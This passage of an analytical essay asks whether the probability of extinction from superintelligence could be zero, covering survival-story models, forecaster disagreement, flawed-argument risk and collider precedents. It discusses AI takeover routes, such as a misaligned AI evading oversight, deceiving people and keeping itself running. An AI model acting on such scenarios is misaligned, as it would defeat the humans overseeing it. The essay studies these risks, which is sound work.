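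If Hahn and Oaksford are right, the word "burden" may be out of place in a dispute about credences, but the argument can be made without it. Suppose a person starts with a probability of 10%. To bring her down to one in a billion, a sceptic would need evidence about 111 million times more likely if humanity will survive than if it will not. To bring her down to zero, he would need evidence that could not exist if extinction were coming. Cromwell's rule rests on this requirement, which ordinary reassuring evidence, such as a run of well-behaved AI systems, cannot meet.

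### Five kinds of route

For step 2 to have any content, someone has to say what the routes are. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort them by intention. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician who left the field for AI safety after winning a Fields Medal in 2026. By omnicide they mean the killing of all or almost all humans. They ask whether anyone intended to kill, and if so, who:

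- nobody, as when an economy that machines run for other machines gradually takes over the land and supplies that people live on;
- states, whose automated forces might escalate a war beyond anyone's power to stop it;
- institutions, such as companies in armed conflict with governments;
- individuals or small groups who want humanity gone and have AI to help them;
- AI systems themselves.

A case that fits two descriptions goes under whichever comes first, so the categories do not overlap. The probability of omnicide is then the sum of the five categories' probabilities, which is zero only if all five are zero.

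Critch and Tsimerman's list is complete by definition, not because they surveyed the dangers. Either somebody intended the killing or nobody did, which would be true even if every category were empty. They fill the categories with invented stories, which they offer as possibilities rather than predictions.

Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios also fit extinction by superintelligence only loosely. The phrase "almost all" includes cases in which some people survive. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling births, so covering extinction would require a sixth category in which people die out without being killed. Some scenarios, including the automated war, would work with AI well short of superintelligence, and a sceptic who denies only that superintelligence will kill everyone need not answer those.

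A sceptic could also rule out several routes to extinction with a single argument. For example, proving that nobody can ever build a superintelligence would rule out every route that requires one.

### Survival stories

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) examines barriers that could prevent extinction. It begins with a two-premise argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes four main ways that could happen.

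- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, and nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. Against this, they cite the pace of progress, the money behind it and the prospect of AI systems improving other AI systems.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research. The ban would have to hold everywhere for thousands of years, while every country and company had a motive to break it.
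- Alignment: powerful AI systems exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy us. The worry is conflict over scarce resources, and over our own attempts to control them.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that does have such goals. Small risks of failure add up over a long period, so the safeguards would have to be nearly perfect.

Doom happens only if all four stories fail. Its probability is therefore a product:

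P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails)

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance that a story fails given that the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins, where a single head saves everyone. They work through several imaginary forecasters, and the last row of the table adds another.

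| Forecaster | Technical plateau fails | Cultural plateau fails | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 65.6% |
| Hopes for a ban | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 47.9% |
| Hopes for alignment | 90% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 21.6% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Strong optimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Certain of alignment | 90% | 90% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

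The pessimist's chance of failure is nine times the strong optimist's at each of the four stages, so their moderate differences of opinion about each story compound, and their final probabilities of doom differ by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561.

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. Someone who is 99% confident in each of the four stories gets an extinction probability of one in 100 million, and greater confidence short of certainty makes that number smaller but never zero. A sceptic who finds all four stories plausible can therefore assign zero only if she is also completely certain of at least one of them, given that the earlier ones have failed.

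The table is a less reliable guide to the size of the probability. Its "doom" includes near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as well as extinction, and the table covers a few thousand years. Someone estimating the risk only up to 2100 could reasonably have more confidence in a technical plateau, because it would need to last only 74 years.

It is also easy to underestimate the conditional probabilities, which makes extinction look too unlikely. Suppose a forecaster thinks alignment and oversight each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of both would be 1%. But an AI system whose goals conflict with ours has a reason to evade oversight, so the chance that oversight fails once alignment has failed might be 60%, and the chance of both failing would then be 6%.

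Leaving ways to survive off the list has the opposite effect and makes the estimated risk too high. Cappelen and colleagues mention stranger ways to survive, including a stable stand-off between rival AI systems, people merging with machines, and repeated good luck. They treat most of these as special cases of alignment or oversight. A reader who instead added a fifth story with a 50% chance of success would halve every figure in the last column.

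They conclude that the probability of doom is at least 5%. By their arithmetic, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must also give alignment or oversight more than a 75% chance of working if the plateaus fail, to get below 5% (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05). They think that is too confident. It may be, but many people are that confident about other technologies, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether such confidence is justified here.

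The three philosophers also say openly that talking about survival instead of destruction puts the burden of proof on sceptics. Changing the subject cannot do that by itself, because a sceptic could change it back and demand stories of destruction. The shift is fair against someone who assigns probability zero, since she claims certainty and it is natural to ask which survival story she is certain of. Against someone who says 0.1%, the shift is mostly a matter of presentation.

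### Russell's teapot

In 1952 the philosopher Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small for any telescope to find. He thought it would be absurd to believe in the teapot because nobody could disprove its existence. The sceptical essay *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024) similarly argues that the evidence for existential risk from AI is so thin that anyone who accepted it would have to accept many other wild claims as well.

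The burden-of-proof argument is a good objection to believing that AI will kill everyone, but it does not support a probability of zero. Russell said in a later letter only that nobody thinks the teapot likely enough to take into account in practice, which makes its probability negligible. Someone who thought extinction by superintelligence was as unlikely as the teapot would still be giving it a probability above zero.

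The comparison also ignores that several companies are trying to build superintelligence, while nobody is trying to put a teapot into orbit between the earth and Mars. If a company spent billions of pounds on that, the teapot would become much more probable. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at AI conferences, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. They could all be wrong, and the question combined extinction with disempowerment, but no comparable share of astronomers has ever worried about the teapot.

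Russell's example does show how little the burden-of-proof argument proves, because an orbiting teapot and ghosts also have probabilities above zero. If "above zero" were all that could be said about extinction by superintelligence, there would be no more reason to take it seriously than to take them seriously.

### Andreessen's charge that the claim is untestable

In the 2023 essay that called killer AI a category error, Andreessen argued that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He said that evolution has not bred it to fight for survival, that it does not want anything, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also called the people who warn about killer AI unscientific, asking what hypothesis anyone could test, what would falsify it, and how we would know that we were getting into danger. He complained that their usual answer was that he couldn't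 prove it wouldn't happen.

The point about wants, if correct, rules out only one of the five categories, the one in which AI systems themselves intend to kill. Automated weapons could escalate a war, or a small group of people could use AI to commit mass murder, without the AI wanting anything.

In January 2025 Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which never appeared. His main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now says he offered little more than the arguments people think of first, which have standard rejoinders. One is that a chess program has no desires in the ordinary sense but will still take your queen if that helps it win. Gowers says readers need not accept these rejoinders, but anyone who dismisses the risk needs to answer them. This seems to fit Walton's view of argument, in which each good reply obliges the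 other side to respond.

Andreessen is half right about testing. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not refute Hubinger's estimate of just over 10%, which implies a nearly 90% chance of survival. But a probability of zero is no easier to test, since only extinction could refute it.

People can test smaller claims that bear on whether superintelligence will cause human extinction, such as whether an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A sceptic who would raise his estimate of the risk if a system did these things concedes that the question is open to evidence.

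More recent critics direct the charge at the numerical estimates. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, attacks Alexander for putting the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker as calling such figures "moods with decimal points". Harford jokes that people who cannot keep all the strands of the problem in their heads just make up a number. Gold adds that most people who hear "10%" from the head of a safety team will take it for an expert's measurement. These complaints apply equally to Alexander's range, Hubinger's figure and an estimate of zero.

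Andreessen's questions rely on the old maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In Bayesian terms, an extraordinary claim is one with a low prior. The maxim is sound, but people can apply it only after deciding which claim is extraordinary.

### "But how?"

Marcus wants an explanation of exactly how the last person would die. Many sceptics think that anyone who warns of extinction owes such an explanation, and that the warning can be ignored until someone provides one.

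People who warn of extinction have tried to explain how it could happen. Critch and Tsimerman wrote their classification to answer the question "But how?". Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps the steps from hazard to harm for six dangers, including a sudden and a gradual loss of control. The scenario "AI 2027", which Alexander co-wrote, follows one course of events until the last survivors are hunted down. Pinker quotes this ending at the start of his essay, under the heading "Really? Really?"

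His incredulity is reasonable, because every added detail makes a story less probable. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A scenario that specifies dates, weapons and a share price will almost certainly be wrong in some detail. But the probability of extinction is the total over every scenario that leads to it, including those that nobody has written down. Someone can therefore disbelieve each story and still give extinction a substantial probability, just as a lottery player can expect each ticket to lose while knowing that one will win.

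A common reply is that a beginner facing a chess champion can predict that she will lose without knowing which moves will beat her. Predicting the moves would require her to play as well as the champion. This is a fair answer to a demand for the exact plan, but it is weaker as evidence that the plan would succeed, because champions have beaten beginners countless times and no superintelligence has yet competed against humans. Also, a chess player only has to checkmate one king to win. Killing every person on earth, including those in mines, submarines and polar stations, is much harder than defeating humanity.

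Marcus still has a case on that point, because three of Critch and Tsimerman's stories end with most or almost all people dead. Someone who gives extinction a probability of 10% should explain what would happen to the survivors. But a person doesn't need a plan to say only that the probability is above zero, since she is claiming only that nobody can rule one out.

People who warn about AI already seem to give slightly longer arguments in public than optimists do. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them. Pessimistic conclusions rested on 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones on 5.47. They suggest that the pessimists may have felt compelled to argue more fully. The gap is small, and a longer argument is not always better,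 because if the conclusion needs every premise, each additional one is another thing that could be false.

### From "not zero" to "likely"

A sceptic who admits that he can't rule out extinction concedes only that its probability is above zero. The admission doesn't support a debater's figure of 10%, because one in a billion is also above zero.

Careful writers avoid this step. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* has two premises: AI is likely to change every aspect of life faster than anything in human history, and people find it hard to steer rapid change when powerful groups want different things. It concludes that the result could possibly be terrible for humanity, but takes no position on how likely that is. Even so, "nontrivial" in the title is stronger than "possible", and the two premises alone do not justify it.

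*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* goes further with what it calls an "ultra-minimal" argument. The premises are that there is at least a 1% chance that superintelligence arrives within five years, and that we cannot be confident of surviving long afterwards. The conclusion is that we should not neglect credible near-term risks of disempowerment or extinction. The size of the risk depends on what "cannot be confident" means, since a person who is 95% sure of survival and a person who is 50% sure might both say that they are not confident. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving within five years and a 5% chance of killing everyone soon after it does, the probability of extinction is 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000. If the second figure is 50%, the probability is one in 200. The argument therefore needs an estimate of the chance of extinction after superintelligence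 arrives, which the paper does not give.

Sceptics make the same mistake in reverse when they infer "it will not happen" from "nobody has shown that it is likely". A jury that acquits for lack of proof has not found that the defendant is innocent. *Is AI an Existential Risk?* sets a more defensible standard, under which people should call something an existential risk only after stating the dangers and showing that their probability is more than negligible. That is a sensible rule for using an alarming label, but a danger that fails the test may still have a probability above zero.

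### Where forecasters put the burden

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 22 people together to find out why they disagreed about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) reports the results. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, meaning generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. The other eleven were specialists worried about AI. Over eight weeks both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31.

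The participants were estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

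The debate had little to do with even this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI after the release of GPT-4. The organizers had recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so the medians don't represent wider opinion. But the two groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so a simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap.

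The groups also agreed on a good deal. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried participants 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. They also gave similar chances, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people miserable within the next thousand years, though the worried group expected this much sooner.

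Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that had lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. The worried participants found it more extraordinary to claim that people would survive alongside something more intelligent than themselves, since the arrival of a more intelligent species had often been fatal to others.

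Each group was in effect asking the other to meet the burden of proof. In Bayesian terms, the two burdens were equal. The median sceptic would have needed evidence 333 times as likely if catastrophe was coming as if it was not to move from 0.10% to 25%. The median worried participant would have needed equally strong evidence in the opposite direction to move from 25% to 0.10%. The sceptics' median actually rose to about 0.12%, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.2 instead of 333.

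One participant, under the pseudonym Teshi, named the two ways of reasoning. In "default-success" reasoning, a forecaster lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplies their probabilities. In "default-failure" reasoning, she lists the things that must go right for humanity to survive and multiplies those. If each list has four items and every item has a 50% chance, the first method gives a 6.25% probability of catastrophe and the second gives 93.75%. Both calculations are valid for the lists they start from, so the dispute is about which list describes the world. Cappelen and his co-authors meant their survival-stories model to put sceptics on the defensive, but it uses default-success reasoning, since it requires four separate failures before humanity dies out.

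The groups did find some evidence that would matter to both. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown. A sceptic, called Flint in the report, gave this a 1% chance and said that such a finding would raise his or her estimate of catastrophe from 1.1% to 1.3%. Riley, who was worried, gave it a 55% chance, and would move from an estimate of 30% to 35% if the answer was yes and to about 24% if it was no. For most pairs of participants, though, even the best such question was expected to close only a small part of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the sceptics would learn most from hearing that superforecasters had become worried, whereas the median sceptic would learn nothing from a change of heart among alignment researchers.

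Unprompted arguments follow a similar pattern. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from the podcast and looked for the disagreements that the others depended on. About 40% of these were over what causes what, 26% over what will happen, 19% over present facts and 11% over values. In one pairing, LeCun argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technology. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that permanent control of a superintelligence would need complex software to stay free of bugs forever, which no software has done, and that there would be no second attempt after extinction. Each man can cite history in his support, and each could say that the other is predicting something unprecedented.

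Neither starting point leads to zero. The sceptics' final median was 0.12%, or about one in 830. On the survival-stories model, a forecaster would reach that figure by giving each of the four stories an 81% chance of success, and would reach the worried group's 20% by giving each a 33% chance. These conversions are rough, because the model covers a longer period and a somewhat different set of outcomes. To get as low as one in a billion, a forecaster would have to give every story a 99.4% chance of success.

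## Whether any argument or test could show that the risk is zero

Suppose a sceptic publishes an argument that no superintelligence could kill everyone, and experts find no mistake in it. They may still have missed one, which limits how far the argument can lower anyone's credence in extinction by superintelligence.

### Allowing for a mistake

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how much the chance of a flawed argument matters when scientists have given a disaster a tiny probability. When scientists calculate that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, that is its probability assuming their argument is sound. Everyone else needs to know the overall probability of the catastrophe, which takes into account the chance that the argument is unsound.

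Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. X must happen either with A true or with A false, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Rewriting each term as a conditional probability gives

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument yields a probability of one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 100 chance of happening if it is. Then

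P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The total is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the argument's figure of one in a billion. Almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake, so if the scientists lowered their figure to zero, the total would fall by only about 0.01%.

When an argument concludes that a catastrophe is impossible, P(X given A) is zero and the formula shrinks to

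P(X) = P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The probability of extinction is above zero unless the argument against it has no chance of being flawed, or extinction could not happen even if the argument were flawed. A sceptic who believes the latter does not need the argument, because she would be certain without it.

Ord and colleagues use error rates in other work to estimate how often arguments fail. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 63 papers in every million. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit because many flawed papers are not retracted, though they allow that physicists may make fewer errors than medical researchers. They also note that hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1 to 2% of cases despite strong reasons to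 be careful. From this they suggest that a 1 in 1,000 chance of error in each simple calculation is not unreasonable.

Arithmetic is only one place where an argument can fail. Ord and colleagues separate three kinds of error and give examples of each:

- Theory: Lord Kelvin calculated from the earth's loss of heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the earth from inside.
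- Model: in 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics but had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium in the bomb.
- Calculation: NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

A premise can also fail after decades of use. Ord and colleagues note that biologists counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46 for more than 30 years. Many proofs that certain problems are hard relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain other problems, in logic, take to solve. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts how a machine-checked proof found by AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026.

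### The risk if the argument is flawed

Ord and colleagues admit that P(X given not A) is the hardest number to choose. Someone who picks it freely can get almost any total. Changing it from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million lowers the total in the example above from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in a billion.

Critics objected that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way a dropped pencil could do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster. This is a good reason not to forbid dropping pencils, but it doesn't establish what probability to assign to the disaster.

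A better guide is what a person would have believed without the argument. Finding a flaw in a proof of safety removes a reason for confidence but doesn't usually add a reason for fear, so her credence in the risk should return roughly to where it was before she read the proof. For the pencil, that is close to zero. For superintelligence, people's priors differ enormously, so the formula cannot settle the dispute about how large the risk is.

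A mistake in an argument is often just as likely to mean that the true risk is lower than the argument's figure as that it is higher. But if the figure is one in a billion, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion, since it can't be below zero. Ord and colleagues accept that their own paper may be wrong too. Even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take the figure of one in a billion at face value, and only a 10% chance that they should revise it to one in a million, the combined estimate would be about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure.

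### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Physicists have twice had to consider whether their work might destroy the world, and each time some said the risk was zero.

In 1942, Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, so if the bomb made the air hot enough, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an authority on nuclear fusion, worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", he recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

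The physicists had satisfied themselves before the first bomb test, but Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the detailed calculations in a report dated August 1946, a year after it. They compared the energy that burning nitrogen would produce with the energy that the hot air would radiate away, and assumed the most dangerous value wherever they lacked a measurement. The losses always exceeded the gains, and they concluded that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started" (wording from Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). But they also noted that the argument was complex and lacked good experimental foundations, and recommended further work.

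The best-known estimate of the odds of ignition may not come from the physicists. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton, in which he called ignition the ultimate catastrophe and said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk it. By Horgan's account, Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. The magazine Nautilus says the threshold in her article was three in a million, about nine times as high. It also questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. The 1946 report compares rates of energy gain and loss and gives no probability of disaster.

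Bethe's wording became more certain over time. Soon after the war he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", according to Time. In the 1970s, replying to an article that repeated Buck's story, he wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He told Horgan that at the test he had worried only that the bomb might fizzle, because he had helped design its initiator.

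Bethe was right, and his case is the best precedent for a sceptic who wants to say zero. He could examine a specific mechanism, and his calculation showed it was safe even on pessimistic assumptions. Under the formula, his "impossible" means that ignition could not happen if the physics and the model were right. He had excellent reasons to trust both, but bomb designers at the same laboratory had good reasons to trust their model of Castle Bravo, which turned out to be wrong. The difference between Bethe's zero and a very small number did not matter in practice in 1945, because the calculation left so little to worry about.

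### Whether a collider could destroy the Earth

In 1999, a similar worry arose about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York State, which would smash gold nuclei together. Some physicists had speculated about strange matter, which contains a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. If strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a small, negatively charged lump of it, called a strangelet, might attract nuclei and convert them until it had consumed the planet. The physicist Frank Wilczek said publicly that this was "not plausible". According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), his comments only brought more inquiries from the press.

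Wilczek and three colleagues then reviewed the danger for the laboratory and concluded, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" all the proposed disasters. They also had evidence that did not depend on the theory of strange matter. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have hit the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

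Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, noticed a gap in this evidence. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray might pass through the Moon too fast to do harm, but one made in a head-on collision at RHIC could be slow enough to stay. They therefore considered collisions in open space, where magnetic fields would slow any strangelets until new stars absorbed them. If those strangelets were dangerous, stars would explode more often than astronomers observe. The physicists calculated from this that the risk was below two in a billion for each year RHIC ran.

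They added that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But at a risk of two in a billion a year, the Earth would be destroyed once every 500 million years on average, so it is strange to call that safe. The physicist Adrian Kent objected to this reasoning in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. He pointed out that a bound 100 million times as high would be consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth within five years. He also noted that Wilczek's group had declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable.

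*Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) described how strangelets with particularly unlucky properties could escape all the bounds from astronomy. The group conceded in a revised version that this was possible. Kent had shown that part of the case for RHIC's safety was weaker than the group first claimed, but he had not shown that RHIC was dangerous, because he accepted that his criticisms left the theoretical arguments for safety untouched.

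In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a further flaw in the earlier argument. Any observer would see an intact planet, even if such disasters were common in the universe. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year. The earlier argument's conclusion was therefore apparently correct, although its reasoning was flawed.

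Ord and colleagues also counted about 30 steps in the CERN group's argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. That is more than a million times the figure of two in a billion that the argument was meant to establish.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine at CERN, raised the same questions in 2008, this time mostly about microscopic black holes. CERN's safety group concluded in its *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) that these presented "no conceivable danger". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had analysed the problem, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument is that reliable. If his had a one in a million chance of being flawed, and the risk in that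 case were also one in a million, the overall risk would be 10⁻¹², or 10²⁸ times his figure.

The LHC analysis was still much stronger than a single calculation because it had three layers. Several physical theories implied that any black holes would evaporate at once. If the black holes did not evaporate, they should keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped any that cosmic rays had made. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. An extra layer helps most when its possible errors are unrelated to those of the others. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

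Ord and colleagues nevertheless thought that the safety report did not settle the question. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so if society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths, the probability had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the report had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flawed report had to be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. That seems too strict, because few physicists would have given a new collider a chance anywhere near 0.15% of destroying the Earth before they read any safety report.

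### Why superintelligence is harder to calculate

The physicists could specify the mechanism of each disaster they feared, and tested laws covered most of it. For the colliders, they also had evidence from nature, since cosmic rays had produced more energetic collisions for billions of years without causing such a disaster.

Nobody has anything similar for superintelligence. The equivalent of the Moon would be many planets whose inhabitants had built superintelligences and survived, and we know of none. We also have no tested theory of what a machine far more capable than people would do, and we would have to examine many routes to extinction instead of one. Unlike nitrogen, a superintelligence with goals that conflicted with ours might search for the cases that a safety argument had missed, which would make P(X given not A) higher than it is for a passive danger.

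*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) says that AI differs from more familiar risks only in degree. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large set of trials either, and people who manage risks often have to work with rough and disputed expert judgments. This is a fair answer to anyone who would ignore AI without a proper statistical estimate. But it does not support a sceptic's claim that the risk is zero, because rough judgments cannot establish certainty.

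### A philosophical argument for safety

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers a philosophical argument for safety. The usual case for existential risk has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The philosophers Müller and Cannon objected that in the first premise "intelligence" covers every kind of thinking, including thinking about ethics, while in the second it means only skill at getting whatever one wants. They argued that a machine that could think well about everything would realize that killing all humans is wrong and would give up any goal that required it.

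Häggström, a mathematician, replies with the standard example of a machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine could consider whether another goal would be better, but its only standard for comparing goals is the number of paperclips. By that standard, keeping its present goal is nearly always best. It could understand human ethics perfectly well and still not care about it.

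He then concedes that his reply would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and whoever knows them must act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out, so he gives the combination a probability strictly between zero and one. This possibility therefore lowers his estimate of the risk, but not to zero.

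Suppose someone gives the combination a 40% chance, and thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20% if it is false and zero if it is true. Her overall estimate is 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. To get to zero, she would have to be certain of three of the most disputed claims in philosophy. Even then the risk might not be zero, because acting on the true morality might not be good for humans. Häggström cites Bostrom's suggestion that if pleasure were the only thing of value, a perfectly moral machine might turn all available matter, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure.

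Häggström defines a risk as any nonzero probability that something will go wrong, which makes it easy for him to conclude that superintelligence poses a risk. He seems aware of this, and warns in a footnote that by "nonzero" he does not mean "very small". He estimates the risk over the next hundred years at around 10%, but he argues for that figure elsewhere, and nothing in his reply to Müller and Cannon supports it over an estimate of one in a million.

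The same calculation applies to any argument that extinction is impossible, whether it appeals to ethics, the limits of computers or the difficulty of killing everyone. The table gives the probability of extinction that remains after someone accepts such an argument.

| Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 50% | Risk if flawed: 10% | Risk if flawed: 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 1% | 0.01% |
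| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

Someone who would otherwise put the risk at 10%, and is 99% sure of an argument for impossibility, ends up at 0.1%, close to the median of the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting study. To reach LeCun's figure of one in ten thousand, she would need an argument with no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Ord and colleagues thought published science might be about that reliable at best, and a philosophical argument about machines that don't exist yet is presumably less reliable. Several arguments or survival stories together could lower her estimate further, but only to the extent that they would not all fail for the same reason.

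### RAND's attempt to rule extinction out

In 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried a more practical approach. Michael Vermeer, who proposed and led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his two colleagues were sceptical about extinction by AI. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. Even a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The hypothesis was useful because a single good counterexample would refute it.

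They did not ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. They examined three possible means: nuclear war, disease and deliberate damage to the climate. In each case they compared what extinction would require with what an AI might be able to do. They concluded that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
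- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough;
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had gone.

The RAND researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. They could not say whether extinction through disease was likely, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility". They called damage to the climate a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they were unsure what part AI would play. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes these findings from the full report. Vermeer himself says that killing everyone would be immensely hard, but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it.

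So three sceptics tried to defend a probability close to zero and could not. Their work is also some of the best evidence that extinction is much harder to cause than a catastrophe, which should lower the estimates of people who quickly infer one from the other.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods RAND studied. It added that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the population. An AI that took control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

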